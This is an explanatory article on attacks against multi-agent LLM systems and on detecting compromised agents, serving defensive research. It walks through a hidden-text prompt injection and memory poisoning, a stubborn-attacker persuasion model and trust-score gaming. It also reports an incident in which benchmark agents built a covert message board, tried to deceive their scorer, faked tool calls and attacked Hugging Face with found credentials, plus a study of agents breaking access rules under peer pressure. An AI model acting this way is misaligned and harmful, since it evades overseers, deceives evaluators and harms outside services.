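# Detecting compromised agents by consensus in multi-agent LLM systems when the attack is unknown

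## Multi-agent LLM systems, attacks and detection: the basic terms

A multi-agent LLM system consists of two or more agents, each built on a large language model (LLM), whose outputs affect one another. The agents divide a job, exchange messages and often share files or a memory. Developers already use such systems for software engineering, scientific research and medical triage (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS*). An attacker who compromises one agent can use it to manipulate the others. Some defences try to find the compromised agent by having the agents vote or by using software to compare their behaviour. Detection is hardest when the attack is of a kind nobody prepared for, because there is no known pattern to search for.

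In an invented example, a system has five agents that can all read and write one memory store. A planner splits the job into steps, a researcher searches the web, a coder writes programs, a reviewer checks the code and a reporter writes up the outcome. A user asks them to choose an open-source library for reading scanned invoices and to write a script around it. The researcher opens a web page that compares such libraries. Part of the page is white text on a white background, which a human visitor can't see but a language model receives as ordinary text. This hidden passage instructs any AI system to recommend a library that the attacker controls, and to record in memory that the security team has approved it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this mechanism, in which a document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search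 silently corrupts its long-term memory.

### Agents, rounds and links

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, requires a multi-agent system to have at least two separately addressable participants that can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. The five agents in the example would meet this requirement even if they all ran on the same model. Asking one model the same question five times and keeping the most frequent answer would not count as a multi-agent system.

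*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as having four parts: an underlying model, a role, a memory and a set of tools. The role is usually written in the system prompt, the text that the model receives with every input. Memory can mean the current conversation, a store that lasts for one session, or a store that is kept after the session ends. Tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, let the agent act or look things up.

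Work proceeds in message rounds. In each round every agent produces one output from what it has in front of it, which Wang and colleagues write (in slightly simplified notation) as

$$R_i^{(t)} = C_i\left(P_{\text{sys}}^{(t)},\ \{q\} \cup \{R_j^{(t)} : j \in N_{\text{in}}(i)\}\right)$$

Here $R_i^{(t)}$ is the output of agent $i$ in round $t$, $P_{\text{sys}}$ is the system prompt, $q$ is the user's request, and $N_{\text{in}}(i)$ is the set of agents that can send messages to agent $i$. Each agent waits until its senders have finished. If two agents write to each other, they can't both wait, but each can instead read the other's output from the previous round. At the end of a round, an aggregation step turns the outputs into one answer by taking a majority vote, having one agent write a summary, or using the last agent's output.

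In the formula, the other agents' messages are additional text alongside the user's request. He et al. note that most frameworks let agents act on the messages they receive without verifying them.

The topology is the graph of which agents can send messages to which. In a chain, the planner writes to the researcher, the researcher to the coder, and so on to the reporter. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) associates this shape with stepwise refinement. In a tree, the planner might sit above the researcher and the coder, with the reviewer and the reporter below the coder, so the researcher's findings reach the coder only if the planner relays them. In a star, one hub, such as the planner, exchanges messages with everyone, and the other four never message each other directly. A star is a tree of depth one, but studies list it separately. In a complete graph, every agent can write to every other.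 With five agents, the chain, the tree and the star each have four links, and the complete graph has ten.

Agents can also influence each other through shared state. MetaGPT, a framework that organises agents like a software company, gives them a common message pool, which is similar to the memory store in the example. The reporter in a chain has no direct link from the researcher, but it can read a note that the researcher left in the store. A diagram that shows only message links therefore understates which agents can influence each other. If the store is persistent, the note will still be there for next week's task.

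### Three routes into an agent

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and has to tell them apart. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace many failures to the point where content that should have remained data begins to steer the agent. According to Chu, the developer's instructions should have the highest priority, followed by those of the operator who runs the system, then the user's, with text from the environment last. In practice, most agent software feeds tool output and web content back to the model as if they carried authority. Most experiments on multi-agent systems test three ways to exploit this weakness.

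**Prompt injection** puts an attacker's instructions into the text that steers an agent. The injection is direct when the attacker writes to the agent, and indirect when the instructions are in material that the agent will read later, like the web page in the example. Experiments often skip the injection and start with agents that are already hostile. For their direct prompt attacks, Wang and colleagues assigned some agents the role of attacker and told them to feed misinformation to the rest. Such a test measures how the group copes with a hostile member, but not how easily an outsider could create one.

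**Memory poisoning** plants false records that the agent will later retrieve, such as invented conversations or doctored entries in an external database. The attacker does not need write access to the memory store. For example, *MINJA*, an attack summarised in *Topology Matters* (2025), plants its records through ordinary queries. Poisoned memory is hard to detect because of the delay between the planting and the harm. Chu observes that the planting looks like a normal write, the later harm follows from a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

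**Tool attacks** work through the agent's tools. A tool may return manipulated results, or its description may carry hidden instructions that the model reads before it ever calls the tool. He et al. raise this danger for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents get tools from third-party servers.

The labels overlap. The hidden text in the example is an indirect prompt injection, it arrives through a tool (the browser), and it becomes memory poisoning as soon as the researcher saves the false approval. Two studies could file the same incident under different headings, so when one claims to cover an attack type that the other missed, the difference may only be in the labels. Rarer routes include a model whose weights contain a backdoor and the interception of messages between agents on different servers.

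### Faulty, compromised and Byzantine agents

Suppose the coder uses the wrong name for a function and the script crashes. The coder is a faulty agent because it made an error that no attacker caused. The researcher that recommends the attacker's library is a compromised agent because altered instructions, memory, tools or weights make its behaviour serve an attacker. The two can look alike from outside, since the researcher might also have made a bad recommendation after reading a legitimate but outdated page.

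"Compromised" can also describe agents that the attacker did not reach first. If the reviewer reads the false approval in memory and approves the library, the reviewer is also serving the attacker. Wang and colleagues' notation allows for this with a set of attacked agents that can grow from round to round as messages spread the damage.

A Byzantine agent may do anything, including telling different peers different things. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper on reliable computing by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. The paper describes generals around an enemy city who must agree on a battle plan by messenger while traitors among them try to cause confusion, and it proves a limit on how many traitors the group can contain and still reach agreement. A Byzantine researcher could tell the coder that the library is approved and tell the reviewer that nobody has proposed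 it. The hidden web page in the example produces a milder fault, in which the agent tells everyone the same falsehood. A defence that tolerates Byzantine agents also handles this milder case, but success against consistent liars does not show that a defence works against agents that adapt their story to the listener.

Yang and colleagues distinguish attackers by their position. An attacker may control outside content, act as an ordinary user, control one or more member agents, or control shared infrastructure such as the coordinator or the memory store. An attacker who controls shared infrastructure may also control the logs that a detector uses.

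### Answering correctly, naming the culprit, noticing something odd

Studies use the word "detection" loosely, and three separate tasks hide behind it.

One goal is to get the right answer even if some agents are bad. If all five agents vote on the library and only the researcher names the attacker's, the group chooses a safe one by four to one, without having to identify a compromised agent.

Another task is to identify the compromised agents. I would expect the vote to do this only if disagreeing with the majority were a reliable sign that an agent is compromised.

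An agent in the minority is not necessarily compromised. Suppose the false note in memory has also misled the coder and the reviewer. The attacker's library now wins by three votes to two, and a rule that suspects the minority would accuse the planner and the reporter, the only sound agents left. In an accusation vote, agents vote on who is at fault rather than on the answer, so they need different evidence. Jing and colleagues treat this attribution, which means finding the agent, message and step that caused the failure, as a separate problem and note that containment is difficult without it.

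The remaining task is to notice unusual behaviour. An anomaly score measures how far an agent's behaviour departs from some reference for normal behaviour. The researcher agent's score may rise because of the hidden instructions, or because today's sources are in German.

Many detectors use anomaly scores to identify compromised agents, which assumes that compromised agents behave unusually. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that attacked agents may produce responses that deviate significantly in meaning from the system's normal patterns. When a compromised agent writes like the others, a high score no longer indicates which agent is compromised.

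### Detectors and the numbers that describe them

A supervised detector learns from labelled examples. Wang and colleagues train theirs on recorded conversations in which every agent is labelled "attacked" or "not attacked". An unsupervised detector learns without labelled attacks. Miao and colleagues train theirs on normal conversations only, then score agents in systems under attack. This still requires some prior knowledge, because someone has to be confident that the normal conversations were free of attacks.

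Suppose that a detector produces these scores for the five agents, after the reviewer has absorbed the false note:

| Agent | True condition | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | normal | 0.2 |
| Researcher | compromised | 0.9 |
| Coder | normal | 0.5 |
| Reviewer | compromised | 0.4 |
| Reporter | normal | 0.1 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen compromised agent above a randomly chosen normal one. With two compromised and three normal agents, there are six such pairs. The detector orders every pair correctly except the reviewer and the coder, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. Scoring agents at random would give 50% on average.

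The AUC measures only ranking, so it is 83% whatever cut-off the operator chooses. The operator still needs a cut-off to act, and it determines the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal agents that the detector wrongly flags. With a cut-off of 0.6, the detector flags only the researcher, so it misses the reviewer but has a false-positive rate of zero. With a cut-off of 0.3, it catches both compromised agents but also flags the coder, one of the three normal agents, which gives a false-positive rate of 33%.

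When attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. For example, if 10 of 1,000 agents are compromised, a 5% false-positive rate produces about 50 false alarms and the detector can raise at most 10 correct ones.

The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack achieves its aim, so it depends on what counts as a case. If the invoice task runs ten times and the final script uses the attacker's library in four of the runs, the rate per run is 40%. If 12 of the 50 answers from individual agents endorse the library, the rate per agent in the same experiment is 24%. Yang and colleagues warn that success rates from different benchmarks cannot be compared unless these definitions match. They also want studies to report usefulness on ordinary tasks separately, because a defence that cut every link between agents would stop any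 attack from spreading by message but would also stop the team from working.

An attack is unknown if the data and rules used to build the detector included no attacks of its kind. For a detector trained only on agents with rewritten role prompts, poisoned memory is an unknown attack, but a new wording of the same rewritten prompt is not. Some studies use "unknown" more loosely.

### From observation to recovery

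Most of the defences follow the same general procedure, whatever their internal machinery.

1. **Observe.** Software, or the other agents, collect messages, memory writes and tool calls. A monitor that sees only messages will miss the false note that the researcher saved in the store.
2. **Score or vote.** A detector computes an anomaly score for each agent, or the agents cast accusation votes.
3. **Decide.** A cut-off or a voting rule turns the scores or votes into a list of flagged agents.
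4. **Isolate.** The system cuts a flagged agent's messages or access. Wang and colleagues remove the agent's outgoing links before the next round.
5. **Recover.** The system repairs what the agent has already changed.

Timing limits what this procedure can prevent. Wang and colleagues run their check at the end of each round, when the other agents may already have read the researcher's recommendation. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot keep a malicious agent out and can only limit how far the attack spreads after the intrusion.

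Isolation also leaves the damage in place. After the researcher is cut off, the memory store still contains the false approval and the coder's script still loads the attacker's library. According to Yang and colleagues, recovery would require tracing everything that descends from the compromise, revoking any authority it passed on, repairing the stored state, and verifying that the system is sound again. In the example, somebody has to delete the false approval, remove the library, and have the coder and the reviewer redo their work from clean inputs.

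## How messages and shared resources spread a compromise

The hidden text in the invoice example reaches only the researcher. Suppose that only the coder can install software. For the attacker's library to reach the user's machine, the compromise has to pass through the team, and each step looks like ordinary teamwork.

### From the web page to the installed library

Yang and colleagues name six interaction interfaces, the points at which information, stored records, decisions or authority cross a boundary in the system. The example starts at *admission*, when the system lets in the web page with its hidden text. *Message transfer* follows when the researcher recommends the library to the coder, who sees a colleague's recommendation and no sign that it came from an outside web page. The false approval reaches the reviewer by *state propagation*, through the memory store.

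The three-to-two vote for the attacker's library is what Yang and colleagues call *collective commitment*. Finally, the coder installs the library. This is a case of *authority transfer and action*, because an outsider's text now steers how the coder uses a permission the outsider never held. The remaining interface, *detection and intervention*, covers the checks and responses the system applies to the other five.

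None of these steps breaks a local rule, because the researcher is allowed to read web pages, the reviewer to consult the memory and the coder to install packages. Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern in control-flow hijacking, an attack in which outside content passes through trusted agents until it reaches one that can run code or send email. The last handover, checked by itself, is a valid request from a valid sender, so a checker has to trace the request back to its origin to see the violation.

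Yang and colleagues also sketch longer chains, in which a compromise spreads, distorts a group decision, gains authority and finally leaks private data. They assembled these chains from separate papers and do not claim that any one study demonstrates a full one.

### What the interaction itself contributes

An attack that succeeds against a team might have succeeded equally well against a single agent. An experimenter can test this by removing a connection between the agents, such as a message link or the shared memory, and running the attack again. If the result hardly changes, the connection transmitted the attack but did little to help it succeed. This would be true of the invoice example if a single agent with both a browser and an installer fell for the page as often as the team does.

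If the attack still works without the interaction but reaches fewer agents, fades sooner or gains less authority, the interaction had amplified it. The invoice example is probably a case of amplification. A researcher working alone would produce one bad recommendation, whereas the team turns it into a stored record, a vote and an installed program. The self-spreading prompts of 2024 are an early case. In *Prompt Infection* and *Agent Smith*, for instance, affected agents passed a malicious input on to other agents.

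A failure comes from interaction between agents if the attack stops working when they don't interact. Suppose one web page defines "the standard package source" as a server belonging to the attacker, and another page, which a different agent reads, advises installing from the standard package source. Each page is harmless alone, but a coder agent that receives both could install from the attacker's server. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment that tested the fragments of such split prompts both alone and combined, which is the comparison needed to show that the combination causes the harm. They also cite work in which a group reached a false belief even though every individual report was true. A filter that inspects one message at a time would miss both kinds of failure.

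Some failures, such as collusion or a rigged quorum, exist only as relations between agents. Removing the relation would also remove the failure being studied, so experimenters have to compare versions of the system that keep the relation.

### How one immovable agent moves a group

The coder and the reviewer changed their minds because of what others told them. The social scientists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of such changes in 1990, and Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied it to LLM agents. In its basic form the Friedkin-Johnsen model is

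$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\,x_i(0) + (1-s_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of agent $i$ after round $t$. In the invoice example, 0 could stand for full confidence in a safe library and 1 for full confidence in the attacker's. The stubbornness $s_i$, between 0 and 1, is the share of each new opinion that comes from the agent's starting opinion. The rest comes from a weighted average of all current opinions, including the agent's own. Agent $i$ gives agent $j$ the weight $w_{ij}$, and the weights each agent gives add up to 1. Abedini and colleagues use a version with a separate parameter for how much an agent holds on to its current opinion.

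In a simple example, two honest agents start at 0, an attacker always stays at 1, and every weight is 1/3. If the honest agents have no stubbornness, each moves to (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33 in the first round, then to 0.56 and 0.70. Their distance from the attacker shrinks by a third every round, so they converge to 1. With $s = 0.5$, half of each new opinion stays anchored at 0. The honest agents then move to 0.17, 0.22 and 0.24, and settle at 0.25, the solution of $x = 0.5 \times (2x + 1)/3$.

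Adding honest agents greatly reduces the effect of the compromise if those agents are stubborn, but only delays it if they are not. With nine honest agents and ten equal weights, stubborn agents settle at 1/11, or about 0.09. Agents without stubbornness still end at 1, but after ten rounds they have reached only 0.65, compared with 0.98 for the pair.

An attacker can sway the group just by refusing to change its position, even if it has no special reputation or competence. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of an open network where agents from different providers collaborate, and one provider configures its agent to push the group in a particular direction. That agent never takes control of the others or changes their instructions.

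Position matters as well. Abedini and colleagues derive the attacker's share of the group's average final opinion for different topologies. For an immovable attacker at the hub of a star with $N$ agents, the share is

$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\psi$$

where $\psi$ is the fraction of an honest agent's settled opinion that comes from its neighbours rather than from its own starting point. The $1/N$ is the attacker's own opinion. With six agents and $\psi = 0.5$, the hub attacker has a share of 58%. Their formulas for the other positions give 31% in a complete graph and 23% at the edge of a star, if every agent pays its neighbours equal attention. An attacker at the hub doesn't have to compete for attention, because the outer agents hear from nobody else.

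### How well the model fits LLM agents

To test the model, Abedini and colleagues ran groups of four to eight agents on six language models, using 100 multiple-choice questions about common sense and 100 about choosing software tools. They gave one agent a random wrong answer as its own belief and told it to keep defending that answer. The agents deliberated for ten rounds and in each round stated a probability for each option. The researchers afterwards fitted the formula to these probabilities; the agents did not calculate with it themselves.

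The model fit the data well, with R², the share of the variation it accounts for, ranging from 0.851 to 0.982 across language models and tasks. When the researchers fitted only rounds 0 to 7 and forecast rounds 8 to 10, R² ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest language model, had the lowest values in both cases.

The forecast is a fairly easy test because opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, and a value that has stopped changing is easy to predict. The data are also the agents' own reports about questions with a fixed set of options. It is not yet known whether a team that writes software together over several days would follow the formula as closely.

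The attack success rate also followed the order that the formulas predict for the attacker's position. In groups of six, it averaged 65% with the attacker at the hub of a star, 33% in a complete graph and 24% with the attacker at the edge of the star. These rates are close to the calculated shares of 58%, 31% and 23% only by accident, because 0.5 was an arbitrary value for $\psi$ and the experiments measured a different quantity, how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

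### Limiting the attacker's influence

According to the model, a group could be protected by making its honest agents harder to sway, adding more of them, or lowering the weight they give to the attacker. Abedini and colleagues tried all three. Prompts that made honest agents more stubborn and more persuasive generally reduced attack success, although Ministral-3-14B remained highly vulnerable. Going from four agents to eight also generally helped, but did not cancel the advantage of an attacker at the hub. However, extra agents use more computing power, and stubborn agents may fail to agree when agreement would be right.

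Lowering the attacker's weight avoids these problems, but it requires working out which agent to trust less. In Abedini and colleagues' trust-adaptive defence, a central operator does this with questions whose answers it already knows. In the *warm-up* version, the agents answer ten such questions before the real work starts. Each agent's trust score is then fixed at its accuracy squared, so an agent that gets 80% right receives 0.64. The *sparse* version starts every agent at 0.5 and updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. A combined version does both. The operator attaches the scores to the agents' messages, and the agents are prompted to follow a trust-weighted tally instead of a simple majority.

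The table shows attack success rates, averaged over topologies and both sets of questions. The "adaptive" attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly, then turns hostile.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary attacker, sparse | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
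| Ordinary attacker, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive attacker, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Adaptive attacker, combined | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

Against an ordinary attacker, the warm-up version of the defence lowers the attack success rate on every model. The sparse version raised it from 10% to 16% on MiniMax-M2.5, although Abedini and colleagues describe the defence's effect as consistent.

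The adaptive attacker exploits the warm-up version of the defence by earning a high score. That score never changes, and the other agents are instructed to follow whoever scores highly. On GPT-OSS-120B, attack success rises from 9% without any defence to 95% with the warm-up version. The combined version undoes most of this damage, but on three of the five models the adaptive attacker still does better against it than an ordinary attacker does against no defence.

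The approach is attractive for unknown attacks because the trust score depends on whether an agent's answers are correct, so the operator doesn't need to know how the attacker got in. However, it needs questions with known answers and a central position from which to ask them, which the open networks that motivated the study may not offer. An attacker could also answer correctly on everything except the one decision it cares about, as Abedini and colleagues acknowledge. The researcher in the invoice example, for instance, would pass any test that didn't ask about invoice libraries.

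### The software cache that became a message board

In those experiments, the researchers decided which agents could communicate, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI created their own channel. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

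The agents all fetched software packages through one internal repository, and its cache showed each agent what the others had fetched. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified vulnerability could not be used to gain access. On 8 July, an agent stuck on such a task noticed that it could create directories in the cache and that other agents could read their names. It posted a request for help as a directory name. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the directory names as a message board.

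OpenAI intended the agents to have no links to one another. However, any agent that found one shared resource could use it to write to any other agent, needing only permission to install packages. Some agents soon became coordinators. One sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

In most of this work, the agents were trying to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. The next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose files. Another agent reproduced the exploit and posted its version, and hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in. About 700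 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

The incident is evidence of how quickly harmful behaviour can spread through something nobody designed as a channel, at least among agents with a common goal. It is not an example of an attacker taking over a team, because no outsider had compromised these agents. About 95% of the participants also ran on the same research model, which may have made them easier to persuade.

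Most agents that recognised the breach carried on. According to Wijk and colleagues, they realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the findings to be useful to the group and because they tended to help their peers. At least one agent refused to take part after judging the activity malicious. The investigators' timeline shows no agent warning a human, but they may have missed a warning, since small parts of the record are missing and they left most of the reading to AI agents that they themselves call unreliable. The attack lost momentum when many runs stopped at once early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

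The agents could object using signals they had developed, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, but the recorded examples mostly concern shared files and machines, such as who could overwrite what. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that the board showed no hold on them and concluded that it was free to explore what they gave access to, so the group's conventions had in effect replaced the operator's rules.

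The incident also matters for any detector that reads logs, because about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, where the record showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes that investigators found were all small tests, but the investigators acknowledge that they could have missed more sophisticated ones.

### Teammates who change their minds

OpenAI later published some of the agents' messages. In one, an agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope but continued anyway, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, quotes this message in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* and reports the company's experiment on how far teammates can sway an agent.

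The agent worked in a simulated finance team. Its instructions barred it from opening a certain folder, but it needed a file from that folder to write its report. The correct response was to report the obstacle and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a shared board with updates from ten scripted teammates. Check Point tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, and ran each condition hundreds of times.

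Direct persuasion made the agent less likely to open the restricted folder. It opened the folder in 33% of runs without persuasion, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they made an argument about costs and benefits, and 17% when they asked it to return a favour. In the main series, the teammates first agreed with the rule, and some later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder, but gave no reasons and asked for nothing. The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate reported this, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did.

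These results are hard to reconcile with the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In the model, neighbours influence an agent only through their current opinions, so a teammate who switches to favouring breaking the rule should have no more influence than one who favoured it from the start. The weights also can't be negative, so an argument for breaking the rule should never make an agent more obedient. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like new information, whereas open pressure is easy to recognise as pressure. If this is right, the attacker that never changes its position, which did so well on multiple-choice questions, may be a poor model for attacks on explicit rules. An attacker might do better against such rules by agreeing with everyone first and then reversing.

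Part of the effect may be a reasonable inference from weak evidence rather than conformity. The agent had seen an unverified message claiming that the restriction no longer applied, and it cited that message on the rare occasions when it explained a violation. Seeing eight teammates suddenly open the folder would make that claim more believable.

The study also used only one unnamed model in one scenario, and Check Point sells a product for the problem the experiment describes. The scripting is perhaps a smaller concern, because Laurmaa reports that messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as scripted ones.

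In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation at all. This omission is the most useful finding for detection, because an investigator who reads only that agent's log would find an unexplained violation. The teammates' influence becomes visible only in the messages the agent had read beforehand and in the comparison with runs where the teammates behaved differently.

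### When interaction corrects errors

When agents are open to each other's influence, an attacker can mislead them, but they can also correct honest mistakes. Suppose the attacker in the three-agent example, which never moves from 1, is replaced by a faulty agent that also starts at 1 but listens to the others. If no agent is stubborn, all three reach 0.33 after one round and prefer the safe library. With $s = 0.5$ for every agent, the two sound agents settle at 0.17 and the mistaken one at 0.67, so it still prefers the wrong library. The same stubbornness that limited the attacker's pull to 0.25 also keeps the mistaken agent from being corrected.

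The experiments by Abedini and colleagues can't show how large this benefit is, because they counted only questions that every honest agent finally answered correctly when there was no attacker. Yang and colleagues note that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the models, the protocols, the roles and the property being protected. Check Point's experiment is consistent with this, since teammates who argued for breaking the rule made the agent more likely to keep it.

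In the model, discussion helps if the agents that are wrong are willing to change their minds and most of the weight lies with agents that are right. Real agents can also check claims, and the message board has examples of claims that were checked and claims that were not. Early on, one agent proposed a method for calculating any task's flag. Another agent extracted a real flag from its target, compared it with the calculated one, and confirmed on the board that the method worked. The agents also believed, from reading the ExploitGym paper, that the scorer would examine their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained this way. To the best of Wijk and colleagues' knowledge, OpenAI ran no such review, and the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages without correcting this belief, and it led to much of their work, including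 the attack on Hugging Face.

The false approval in the invoice example resembles the belief about the scorer. The agents could discuss it for ten rounds without getting closer to the truth, because they would all be reading the same note. To check the approval, they would have to ask the security team.

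## What a vote among agents can and cannot establish

Decades before language models existed, computer scientists studied how a group can agree on a decision and identify its bad members while designing machines that had to keep working when some of their parts failed. They proved exactly how many bad members a group can withstand, but only under assumptions that LLM agents don't automatically meet.

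### Agreement among members who may lie

Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to a single sender, a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. If every member has its own opinion, the group can run the procedure once per member, with each taking a turn as commander, and then apply the same majority rule to the results.

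In the basic version the messages are "oral", which means that the sender controls their entire content and can misreport what others said. The paper assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can notice when a message is missing. Under these assumptions a group with $f$ Byzantine members can reach agreement only if its size $n$ satisfies

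$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

A group of three therefore can't withstand one traitor. Suppose the planner sends an order, either "install" or "wait", to the coder and the reviewer, who then tell each other what they received.

1. In the first case, the planner is honest and tells both to install. The reviewer is compromised and tells the coder that the planner said "wait". The coder has to install, because the planner is honest and gave that order.
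2. In the second case, the planner is compromised. It tells the coder to install and the reviewer to wait, and the reviewer truthfully passes on "wait". The coder has received the same messages as in the first case, so it installs again.
3. The reviewer has heard "wait" from the planner and "install" from the coder. As far as it can tell, the planner is honest and the coder is lying, so it has to wait.
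4. In the second case the coder and the reviewer are both honest, yet one installs and the other waits. This violates the first condition.

More rounds of discussion don't help if the lying agent stays consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this and cite an earlier paper for the rigorous proof.

The limit for larger groups follows from the limit for three. If six agents could withstand two traitors, three agents could withstand one by each playing two of the six parts. One traitor among the three would then corrupt at most two parts, which the six-agent procedure is assumed to tolerate. Lamport and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for approximate agreement, where the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

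Four agents can withstand one traitor. Suppose the reporter joins the group as a third recipient. Each recipient tells the other two what the planner said, then follows the majority of the three values it holds. If the planner is honest and one recipient lies, the two honest recipients each hold two correct values out of three. If the planner is the traitor, all three recipients are honest, so they end up with the same three values and reach the same decision. Withstanding two traitors takes seven agents and a third round of messages, so the team of five can withstand only one.

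### Agreement without a culprit

Suppose the coder in the four-agent procedure hears "install" from the planner and the reviewer, and "wait" from the reporter. The reporter may be lying about its order, or the planner may have given it a different one. The coder can't tell which, so the procedure doesn't identify the traitor, but it still protects the decision because the majority is "install" in both cases.

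Lamport and colleagues also consider messages with signatures that nobody can forge and everybody can check. With such signatures, agreement is possible whatever the number of traitors. If the planner sends contradictory orders to the coder and the reviewer, the two can show each other the signed originals. Only the planner could have signed both, so they know it is the traitor and can apply a fixed rule, such as "wait if the orders conflict".

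Signing messages also reduces the number of links agents need to reach agreement. Unsigned messages require many separate paths between agents, but with signed messages the honest agents only need to be connected through one another. A star network with a compromised hub fails even this weaker requirement, because the other agents can communicate only through the hub.

However, signatures expose a traitor only if it contradicts itself, and the researcher in the invoice example never does. Lamport and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in hardware. If a faulty input device supplies a meaningless value, their procedure can only ensure that all processors use the same meaningless value. For important inputs, they recommend redundant devices, such as several radars. The invoice team would similarly need several independent sources about the library, since more agents reading the same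 web page would only agree on the same false claim.

### Members that test each other

The classical theory closest to an accusation vote is system-level diagnosis, which Preparata, Metze and Chien introduced in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966). They modelled a computer as a set of units that can test one another, where each test gives a verdict of 0 for "works" or 1 for "defective". According to *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks* (Ahlswede and Aydinian, 2007), the model assumes that fault-free units always give correct verdicts, that the verdicts of faulty units are unreliable, that faults are permanent, and that at most $t$ units are faulty. Under these assumptions, a system is $t$-diagnosable in one step if the verdicts always suffice to identify every faulty unit.

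Preparata and colleagues wrote about broken hardware, but their model lets a faulty unit give any verdict, including those that colluding attackers would choose. Their results therefore also apply to compromised agents.

One-step diagnosis requires $n \ge 2t+1$. Suppose all five agents test each other and two of them, the researcher and the reviewer, are compromised. The planner, the coder and the reporter are honest, so they all vouch for each other. The compromised agents can vouch for each other and for honest agents, but no honest agent will vouch for them. The three honest agents are therefore the largest group whose members all vouch for one another.

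Someone who sees only the verdicts can identify these three as honest. If the planner is honest and vouches for the coder, then the coder is honest. The three agents vouch for one another in a circle, so either all are honest or all are compromised. Three compromised agents would exceed the limit of two, so all three are honest, and their verdicts on the remaining agents are correct.

When two of four agents are compromised, the two honest agents can vouch for each other and accuse the compromised pair, while the compromised pair does the same in return. The votes could be exactly the same if the two pairs swapped places, so no analysis of the votes can show which pair is compromised.

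This model can handle two compromised agents out of five, whereas agreement with unsigned messages would need seven agents. It needs fewer because it makes stronger assumptions, including that no compromised agent can fool an honest tester. According to Thulasiraman and Su's survey *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, most algorithms for this model also run on a single highly reliable supervisor. Because the supervisor reads all the verdicts, a compromised agent can't report different verdicts to different peers.

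### Who has to test whom

Even with enough agents, a vote may not settle which ones are compromised if the wrong agents test each other. Suppose each of the five tests only the next in a ring: planner, researcher, coder, reviewer, reporter, and back to the planner. The planner accuses the researcher, and all the other verdicts are favourable. If at most two agents are compromised, the researcher must be one of them. Otherwise the planner's accusation would be false, and the planner would be compromised. So would the reporter, which vouched for the planner, and the reviewer, which vouched for the reporter, making three. The coder's status remains open because only the compromised researcher tested it.

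The ring still allows what Preparata and colleagues call sequential diagnosis, in which the system finds at least one faulty unit, repairs it and tests again. Once restored, the researcher can give a reliable verdict on the coder. Sequential diagnosis requires fewer tests, but Ahlswede and Aydinian note that it usually assumes implicitly that no new faults appear along the way. That assumption could fail here, because the restored researcher could become compromised again by reading the false approval in the shared memory.

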